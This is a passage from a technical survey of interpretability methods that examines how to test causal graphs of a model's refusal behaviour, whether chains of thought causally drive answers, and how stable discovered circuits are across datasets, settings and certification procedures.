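An actual rate of 88% would mean that something was wrong, if there were enough prompts to rule out chance. For example, violent words might affect refusal directly, and the algorithm might have missed the hidden common cause in step 2. As with self-compatibility, we couldn't tell from the failure which part of the reasoning was wrong.

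Even if the actual rate is 73%, every arrow in the graph may point the wrong way. If the algorithm had returned refusal → perceived harm → violent words, violent words and refusal would still be unrelated once we know perceived harm, so the formula and the prediction would be the same.

Schkoda and colleagues compare the prediction error with that of a baseline that uses no causal information. The baseline assumes that the two variables are unrelated once we know the values of all the others. For this three-variable chain, it gives the same prediction as the graph, so a correct prediction is no evidence for the graph. In a larger graph, the causal prediction uses only the parents of the two variables. The researchers recommend comparing it with predictions that use random sets of the same number of variables. If the graph is right, those predictions will often be worse.

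Schkoda and colleagues prove that when the two variables are continuous, data that measure each with the remaining variables, but not with the other, normally can't determine how the two are related, or even whether their correlation is positive or negative. Any definite prediction needs a further assumption, which the causal graph can supply.

Not every pair can be tested. If perceived harm → violent words → refusal were the correct graph, the two smaller graphs would fit several larger ones, so they wouldn't yield a prediction. Larger graphs usually contain at least one suitable pair, but with graphs learned from simulated data, the method found none in 23% of cases for one algorithm and 3% for another.

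In these simulations, the prediction error was larger when the algorithm had made more mistakes. Its rank correlation with the number of wrong arrows was 0.66 for one algorithm but only 0.23 for the other. The correlations were higher, at 0.72 and 0.76, for treating directly connected variables as unconnected, a mistake the prediction formula is sensitive to.

The concept graphs described earlier have only five or six variables, so running either test on them would take little compute. But both tests assume the true graph has no cycles, so they would need some adapting for σ-CG. The method's rule against arrows out of the decision would also hide some contradictions. In the pets example, the rule would exclude the arrow from Refusal to Victim, but the causal faithfulness assumption would still be false.

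### Testing a chain of thought by intervention

Researchers can avoid some of these problems if they can change the variables themselves. One such variable is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When a model refuses a request, its chain of thought might read "The user wants to hurt a dog, so I should decline." The model might decline because of this reasoning, or it might have settled on declining as soon as it read the request and written the reasoning as a justification.

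Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, studied this question on arithmetic, maths and logic problems. In one intervention, they replaced the chain of thought with random reasoning and kept the instruction the same. In another, they kept the chain of thought and added a misleading hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is 12". They drew an arrow to the answer if the model's accuracy changed significantly (*p* < 0.01). This gives four possible structures:

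| Structure | Does the chain of thought affect the answer? | Does the hint affect the answer? | Fu and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning justifies an answer the model already holds |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | The model has memorised the answer |

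They regard the causal chain as ideal. DeepSeek-R1 had this structure on multiplication, where random reasoning reduced its accuracy from 0.99 to 0.652 and the hint had no significant effect. GPT-4 had the common cause structure on addition, where random reasoning barely changed its accuracy of 0.998 but the hint lowered it to 0.826.

Reasoning models also write a longer passage of "thinking" before the visible chain of thought, and Fu and colleagues tested its effect separately. They found the ideal structure in 63% of cases for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary language models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, showed the ideal structure on five of six tasks. Models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed it on three.

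Fu and colleagues applied this kind of reinforcement learning to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and repeated the interventions at several points to see how the structure develops. The table shows the number of tasks with the ideal structure and the average effects over six tasks as a percentage of the largest possible effect.

| Training steps | Tasks with the ideal structure | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of the hint |
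|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 61.2% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 53.0% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63.1% | 12.8% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 58.7% | 5.5% |

Fu and colleagues conclude from the steady rise in ideal structures that reinforcement learning strengthens genuine causal relationships, but the average effects don't show this. Random reasoning had a slightly smaller effect at the end of training than at the beginning. The hint had its largest effect after 1,000 steps, mainly because its effect on addition had risen from 7% to 58%. The extra ideal structures appeared because the hint stopped having a significant effect on particular tasks.

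An effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. On the logic dataset LogiQA, the hint's effect fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, which changed the structure from a full connection to a causal chain. Before training, the hint had a larger effect of 3.8% on the FOLIO dataset, but this didn't count as an arrow. LogiQA has 600 questions and FOLIO has 204, so smaller effects were easier to detect on LogiQA. The number of ideal structures therefore depends partly on the size of the datasets.

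The interventions are also narrow. A model may ignore one misleading hint but follow another, such as a claim that an expert has checked the answer. If random reasoning changes the answer, the model must be using its chain of thought, but it might only be copying the last number. A better test of whether the model follows the reasoning would be to replace one step at a time and check whether the answer changes as the new step implies.

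Fu and colleagues found some independent support for their interpretation. They added irrelevant numbers to maths problems and measured the relative drop in accuracy. Over the 2,000 training steps, the drop shrank from 39% to about 17%, so the model had become harder to distract. Across this training run and another that started from a base model, larger gains in ideal structures tended to go with larger reductions in the drop (correlation −0.68, *p* = 0.065). This correlation is suggestive, but it rests on at most eight checkpoints, and in the second run the number of ideal structures went from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to 2.

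## How much does a circuit change when the data or the method changes?

Circuit discovery algorithms, like causal discovery algorithms, return an answer for any data. Running one on 1,000 prompts to find a refusal circuit will produce one, but another 1,000 prompts, or a different setting on the same prompts, might produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and argue that researchers should report its uncertainty.

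### From scores to a circuit

Most methods find a circuit in three steps:

1. Score each connection on each pair of prompts, for example by its indirect effect in activation patching.
2. Average each connection's scores over the dataset.
3. Apply a cut-off, and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero.

The researcher wants to know the average over all the prompt pairs that could have been in the dataset:

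$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, x_{\text{corr}})}\big[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\big]$$

Here *e* is a connection and *S* is its score on one pair. If we estimate this average from *n* independent pairs, the standard error is σ<sub>e</sub>/√*n*, where σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the connection's scores across pairs.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.50, and a connection in a refusal circuit has a true average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.05, so the connection falls below the cut-off in about a third of datasets. A connection with the same standard deviation and a true average of 0.80 practically always passes.

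A circuit can change a lot when its connections' scores hardly change, if many of those scores are close to the cut-off. Suppose 10 connections are far above the cut-off and 20 have true averages exactly on it. Each dataset selects about 10 of those 20, and two datasets both select about 5 of the same ones. The two circuits then share 15 of 25 connections, so their Jaccard index is 0.6. Using more prompts wouldn't make the circuits more alike, because the estimated averages for those 20 connections would still be as likely to fall above the cut-off as below it.

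Méloux and colleagues measured how much the scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. When they calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. It often exceeded the mean when they used edge attribution patching, the fast approximation described earlier.

The exact scores vary because the connection matters more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. The average can be reliable even when the standard deviation is large. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 pairs give a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size becomes a problem when many connections have average scores that close to the cut-off.

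### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied how circuits change with the data in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must predict a year later than the one in the prompt. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts.

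Three tests each changed the data in a different way: drawing 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last two columns use only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover.

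| Change to the data | Jaccard index, as published | Circuit error, as published | Jaccard index, five shared combinations | Circuit error, five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

As an illustration of the bootstrap result, two circuits with 100 connections each would score 0.56 if they shared 72 connections, because those 72 would be 56% of the 128 distinct connections in the two circuits.

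The published averages aren't fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which they considered too simple. On the five shared combinations, the bootstrap circuits look even less stable. Paraphrasing also loses most of its apparent advantage over fresh datasets in circuit error, because that advantage came largely from leaving out subject-verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits had errors of 74% or more.

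Resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than generating new prompts does. This is odd because, for an average, a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size from the same source. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too.

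The circuits' error rates also differ more than resampling would normally explain. On IOI, the two Llama models' circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% and 69% of inputs in the bootstrap test, but on 15% and 22% with fresh datasets. The datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size or content, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.75 is weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

If a proposed refusal circuit disagrees with the model on about 70% of prompts, its instability is weak evidence about whether a good refusal circuit would be stable. Some inaccurate circuits were fairly stable. With fresh datasets, the Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement had an average Jaccard index of about 0.78, but they disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of inputs.

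GPT-2's circuits for subject-verb agreement had a perfect Jaccard index of 1.00 in the bootstrap test. This score is less impressive because the circuit seems to consist of a single connection. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for this model and task, nearly every setting returned a single-connection circuit.

One tentative proposal is that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In the same study's bootstrap test, only the single-connection circuit would pass.

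A standard like this is useful because researchers must rerun their analysis to meet it, but 0.8 has no special justification, as Méloux and colleagues accept. It is also hard for small circuits to meet, since replacing just one connection in a seven-connection circuit gives a score of 6/8 = 0.75. The index counts a connection that barely passed the cut-off as much as the strongest one, so it can't distinguish a circuit that changes only in its weaker connections from one that changes throughout. Any such threshold also needs a limit on circuit error, because the subject-verb circuits came close to 0.8 while failing on most inputs.

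### How much of the instability comes from the scoring

A better scoring method can make circuits more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a weakness in how EAP-IG scores connections. It moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* steps, and multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

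$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here *a*<sup>k</sup> is the activation after *k* steps and *g*<sup>k</sup> is the gradient of the output with respect to it. Suppose the activation rises by 3 in the first step, while the gradient is 2, and by 1 in the second, while the gradient is 0. CEAP gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, which is how much the output rose because of this connection. EAP-IG gives 4 × 1 = 4, because it treats the activation as rising by 2 in each step.

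Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their actual effects, whereas EAP-IG may not. They then compared the circuits each method found in four samples of 1,000 prompts each, using versions of GPT-2 and Pythia on the same three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

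*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more stable circuits for processing animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The researchers repeated the search with three different discovery sets in GPT-2 and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The Jaccard indices between the resulting circuits were 0.8 to 1.0, and circuits made of random connections did not restore the behaviour. Three repetitions are far fewer than 100, but the result suggests that circuits in models larger than GPT-2 can be stable.

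Wu and colleagues also found variation that better scoring doesn't remove. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups.

Averaging over a dataset may explain why this seems to conflict with the average of 0.80 under paraphrase. Suppose a chat model uses one circuit to refuse direct questions and another to refuse requests for stories. If every dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average scores will be similar every time, and the method will return a stable circuit that is a blend of the two. Running the search separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this.

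Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, which comes from simple tasks and small models. New phrasings might mostly reuse a few circuits, as the two groups of templates did.

### Choices in the faithfulness test

Changing the method can have a larger effect than changing the prompts. Researchers first documented this for the measurement of faithfulness, which requires them to ablate part of the model, meaning that they overwrite its activations to remove the information they carry. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe six choices in such a test:

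- **The units.** The researcher can divide the model into layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features.
- **What to overwrite.** It can be a whole component, one connection between two components, or a path through several.
- **The replacement value.** Common options are zero, random noise, an average over many prompts, and the value from one other prompt.
- **The positions.** The test can affect every word in the prompt or only some of them.
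- **The direction.** The researcher can start from a clean prompt and remove information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it.
- **The target.** The researcher can overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

Researchers who reviewed seven earlier studies found that no two used the same combination of testing choices. They tried several combinations on the IOI circuit, which other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Other reasonable tests of the same circuit gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

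A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25/2.25 = 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues take the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores are mostly harmless because they tend to occur when the model's own logit difference is small, and dividing by a small number gives a large percentage. This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't explain why different replacement values give different average scores.

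The choice of replacement value can even change the reference graph. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled Tracr model that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries each character's position to an attention head. The positions are the same for every input of the same length, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another such input has no effect, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero removes the position information, so the connection is then included.

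Earlier researchers had tested discovery algorithms that replace activations with values from other inputs, but they graded the results against a circuit defined by setting activations to zero. The algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the algorithms, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

For a refusal circuit, swapping in activations from "How do I feed a dog?" would leave out the parts that recognise a question, because the original prompt is also a question. Replacing activations with zeros instead would include those parts. Neither circuit is wrong, because the first method tests only for parts that respond to differences between the two prompts, while the second can also pick up parts that respond to what they share.

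### Choices in the search

Changing the settings used to find a circuit has similar effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement value on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They measured each circuit's overlap with the "median" circuit, the most typical of the seven.

On Greater-Than, five settings gave circuits with the same error, 0.20. One of these had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the median circuit, and another had 0.098. The median circuit had 28 connections and the one with an index of 0.086 had 10, so they shared only 3. A third circuit had 16 connections and an index of 0.571, which equals 16/28, so the median circuit contained all 16 and the index was below 1 only because the circuits differed in size.

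All five circuits kept only a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of possible connections. Their identical errors may therefore mostly reflect what the model does when nearly everything is overwritten, rather than show that five different circuits work equally well.

In the IOI results, the replacement values affected the error more than the choice of connections did. Five circuits with between 3 and 12 connections all had an error of 0.69. Two settings produced exactly the same six-connection circuit, but its error was 0.69 when the replacement values came from other prompts and 0.82 when they were averages for each position in the text.

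Méloux and colleagues also collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying several choices at once. Of 32,491 possible connections, only 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most frequent connection, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The search was therefore far from random, but few connections appeared in most of the circuits.

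*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) chooses a circuit by how often each connection survives pruning. It takes one graph of a model's learned features for a single prompt and prunes it with several pairs of cut-offs. Connections that survive every time form the core. Others that survive at least half the time are possible alternatives, and the method treats the rest as noise.

Across nine pruning settings, the average Jaccard index between pruned graphs was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose settings that prune different parts of the graph, so some of this disagreement is by design. If each setting only pruned more strictly than the last, the core would be the strictest circuit.

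Across 20 prompts, patching in the core features from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4 on average. Patching an equal number of random features moved it by 6.8, and patching every feature that survived in at least one setting moved it by 34.2. The core therefore has a real effect but leaves out much of what influences the answer. In a related analysis, the correlation between a connection's survival rate and the effect of removing it was only 0.29.

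### Seven choices at once

Mahale (2026) asks in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts who studied the same model would reach the same conclusion. Mahale asks this because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and circuits could be part of that evidence.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the threshold for choosing the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed used to select the prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One discovery objective crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

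The Jaccard index between two of these circuits averaged 0.14, with a median of 0.04. Only 1% of pairs scored above 0.8. Fixed code then labelled each circuit by where it mostly lay (early, middle or late layers) and by its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two randomly chosen combinations gave different labels 73.2% of the time.

The table shows how often statements still differ when both analysts use the same option for one of the choices.

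| Choice that both analysts fix | Statements that differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on one setting therefore doesn't solve the problem. The seed made almost no difference, although it changes which prompts the analyst uses. This is consistent with the bootstrap results, because individual connections can change while a description as coarse as "early layers, distributed" stays the same.

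Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit with 10 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one that has 10,000. About 18% of all pairs were of this kind.

The two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" (41.1% of the circuits) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale considers these contradictory, but at least 2,692 of the 3,107 circuits with the first statement had 5,000 or more connections. Much of the conflict is between very large circuits and small ones, which could both be accurate at different levels of detail.

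Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements. The statements still disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the discovered circuits contain information about the model, but two analysts would disagree on a very basic question in more than a quarter of cases.

That figure gives every combination equal weight. Most analysts would probably use one of a few popular settings, and Miller and colleagues argue that some choices do have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by overwriting connections. Careful analysts might therefore disagree less.

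The pool of circuits was also unbalanced. The metric that measures the damage from removing a circuit almost always produced one, while the metric that measures how well a circuit works alone failed to produce one 78% of the time. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

Mahale proposes that a statement should count as reliable only if it holds for at least 80% of the defensible combinations, or more under stricter versions. This seems a better test for a safety claim than the overlap between circuits, because it measures whether the conclusion still holds. If an engineer claims that refusal depends on the middle layers, small changes in the list of connections don't matter, but it does matter if a reasonable setting places refusal in the first few layers. The result depends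 on who decides which combinations are defensible, so the engineer has to publish the list of combinations.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a measured overlap. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap a procedure around any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability *p*.
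2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record how often each component is in the circuit.
4. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the certified circuit.

These shares are estimates from 1,000 runs, so the procedure includes or excludes a component only when a statistical test supports the decision, with an overall confidence of 99.9%.

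The guarantee works because a changed example can affect only the runs that keep it. For images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Replacing one image doesn't affect the 60% of runs that delete it, so it can change a component's inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will still appear in more than 55%, a majority.

With *r* changes, the share of runs that keep none of the changed examples is *p*<sup>r</sup>, so the inclusion rate can fall by at most 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>. It stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>) is at least 0.5. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius, the largest number of changes that the guarantee covers:

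$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For images this gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. Each circuit came from 50 images of one class, such as crocodiles.

The theorem states that the decision about each certified component will stay the same, but the proof shows only that a majority of runs will still support that decision. After the replacement above, a component's inclusion rate could fall from 96% to 56%, which is still a majority, but the procedure would then abstain on that component. Rerunning the whole procedure on the changed dataset could therefore produce a different certified circuit, though a component certified as in the circuit would not become certified as out.

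For language, Anani and colleagues used GPT-2 small with 100 prompts per task, and report radii of up to 59. Getting radii this much larger requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which leaves one prompt on average. More than a third of runs would keep none, so the certificate also depends on how the procedure handles an empty dataset. The certified connections are roughly those that the algorithm would select from almost any single prompt. This standard is demanding, but it is easier to meet when all the prompts follow similar templates.

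The certified language circuits matched the standard circuits' 100% accuracy on all three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. For images, the table gives the accuracy of the full ResNet-101 classifier and of each kind of circuit on ordinary images and three of the four shifted collections.

| Images | Full model | Standard circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
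| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 27% to 42% of the network's channels compared with 40% to 70% for the standard ones. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse than certification, so abstaining on uncertain components seems to add to the benefit of averaging. For digital watches, the neurons left out tended to respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. The gain depends on the model. On an image transformer, the peak accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points.

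These accuracies aren't evidence that the circuits describe how the model works. On ImageNet-A, the full model is right only 7% of the time, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time must behave differently from the model on most of these images. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. Testing it on other animals would show whether it can distinguish crocodiles from them or is just biased towards that output.

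A certificate of stability can't rule out such errors, because it only describes how an algorithm's output depends on its dataset. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same connections would be certified as perfectly stable, much as alphabetical sorting passes the self-compatibility test. More realistically, if harm and violent words always occur together in a dataset, the procedure could certify the neurons that detect violent words, and replacing one prompt would rarely change the result.

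The certificate also does not cover changes to the discovery algorithm, the replacement values or the size setting, although Miller and colleagues and Mahale found that such choices can change the result. Anani and colleagues warn that readers could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour. They state that the guarantee holds only for the chosen dataset and the specified kinds of change to it.

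## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Suppose a researcher finds one refusal circuit using direct questions and another using requests for stories, and the two share only a third of their connections. The model might refuse these requests in two different ways, or the difference might come from the choice of samples, since two circuits found on separate samples of direct questions might overlap just as little.

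One way to investigate is to run each circuit on the other's data. The researcher keeps the connections in the question circuit, overwrites all the others, and checks whether the circuit still refuses harmful story requests. If it does about as well as the story circuit, it transfers. Low overlap has at least four explanations, which make different predictions:

| Explanation of the low overlap | Does the question circuit work on stories? | What else should we see? |
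|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise: the circuits differ in connections that barely matter | Yes | Repeated searches on questions alone differ just as much |
| Redundant parts: two heads both signal harm, and each search kept a different one | Yes | The model still refuses without either head, but not without both |
| Too fine a grain: the circuits carry out the same steps through different connections | Yes | The circuits look alike when described by heads or steps |
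| Different mechanisms: the model detects harm in questions and in stories by separate routes | No, and the story circuit fails on questions | Damaging one route affects only one kind of prompt |

Successful transfer is therefore evidence against different mechanisms, but it doesn't show which of the other three explanations is right.

### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. In their main task, copying, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. Four datasets each drew their words from a single frequency band, defined by how often words occur in the models' training text. A fifth, the control, sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. All the words were lowercase, and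 the bands had the same mix of word lengths.

They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find circuits, they used ACDC, which tests a model's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They ran it three times for each model and dataset, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone who looked only at structure could conclude that these models have a special mechanism for rare words.

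The researchers then tested every circuit on every band:

| Model | Average accuracy on the circuit's own band | Average accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 86% |

(The smallest model is bad at this task even when it is intact.)

These circuits differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, a pattern Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialisation. The pattern also appeared within a single band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's connections appeared in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the other circuits' test prompts as on its own.

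The circuits do share important parts. The connections in all five datasets' circuits included most of the heads that researchers already associate with copying, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In the largest model, the connections common to all five recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, but adding those shared by at least three datasets recovered nearly all of the rest. That fits the "too fine a grain" explanation fairly well, though redundancy may also contribute.

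To check whether the method can detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

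In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands. They had a statistically significant advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

### How strong is the evidence for phantom specialisation?

The cross-evaluation is convincing on average, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks.

The researchers added each band's specific connections to the universal core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on other bands. One headline figure, "transfer efficiency", is the second gain as a percentage of the first. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the same band and 73.3 on others, an efficiency of 97%. Across models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

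The paper defines band-specific connections as those found in only one dataset's circuits. But in every model, the gain on the same band equals the difference between the core and the full circuit, even though the paper reports elsewhere that connections found in only one dataset add almost nothing. The test probably added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share. If so, transfer efficiency largely measures the same thing as the cross-evaluation.

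The averages also hide an asymmetry. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The intact model scores at least 92.9% on every band, so it can handle the rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the bigger rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the others. This is plausible, because for subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently bigger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Still, a common-word circuit that loses this much accuracy on rare words can't fully substitute for a rare-word circuit.

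They also swapped activations between bands in the intact models. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model and layer 21 of 24 in another. The model may have already computed the answer by then. The result shows that different bands store the answer in a compatible form, but it is weaker evidence of how the model computed it.

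For reasons the researchers could not explain, the models' answers stabilized in later layers for rare words than for common ones. A model can therefore process two kinds of input differently even when their circuits are interchangeable.

Finally, the result depends on testing individual connections. Many studies use a looser test that keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. Under this test, the universal core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. The looser test could easily make two circuits seem interchangeable because it keeps connections that neither circuit contains.

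### Circuits that succeed on different prompts

Mahale varied seven choices of method and considered phantom specialisation the main objection to the study's conclusions. If all the circuits did the same thing, the differences in how analysts described them would matter less. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right.

On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Some of this agreement is luck. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

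$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015, and concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
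| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices, mostly of method |
| Models | Five Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Tasks | Copying and subject-verb agreement | Indirect object identification |
| Faithfulness measure used to select circuits | Distance between the circuit's and the model's output distributions | One of four metrics, including the damage from removing the circuit |
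| Functional test | Average accuracy on other datasets | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |
| Granularity | Individual connections | Individual connections, then statements about layers and size |

Agreement between circuits depends heavily on which ones are selected. For copying, every circuit in the four larger Pythia models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits did about as well as guessing between the two names. Two circuits that are nearly guessing can't agree much more often than chance, so we can't infer much from their low kappa about whether the model has different mechanisms.

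The larger circuits are more puzzling, because we would expect them to fail on some of the same difficult prompts. Yet kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even for circuits with 10,000 connections, almost a third of the model. One possible reason is that different settings used different prompts, and Mahale doesn't say whether the comparison used a common set. Comparing one circuit's result on one prompt with another circuit's result on a different prompt would give a kappa near zero, whatever the circuits were doing.

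The copying circuits might also have a low kappa. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their average accuracies were 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated.

The two results therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Two circuits can have nearly the same accuracy on every dataset and still fail on different prompts. This can happen even when both circuits capture the same mechanism, because each leaves out many small contributions, and these omissions could change the answer on different borderline prompts.

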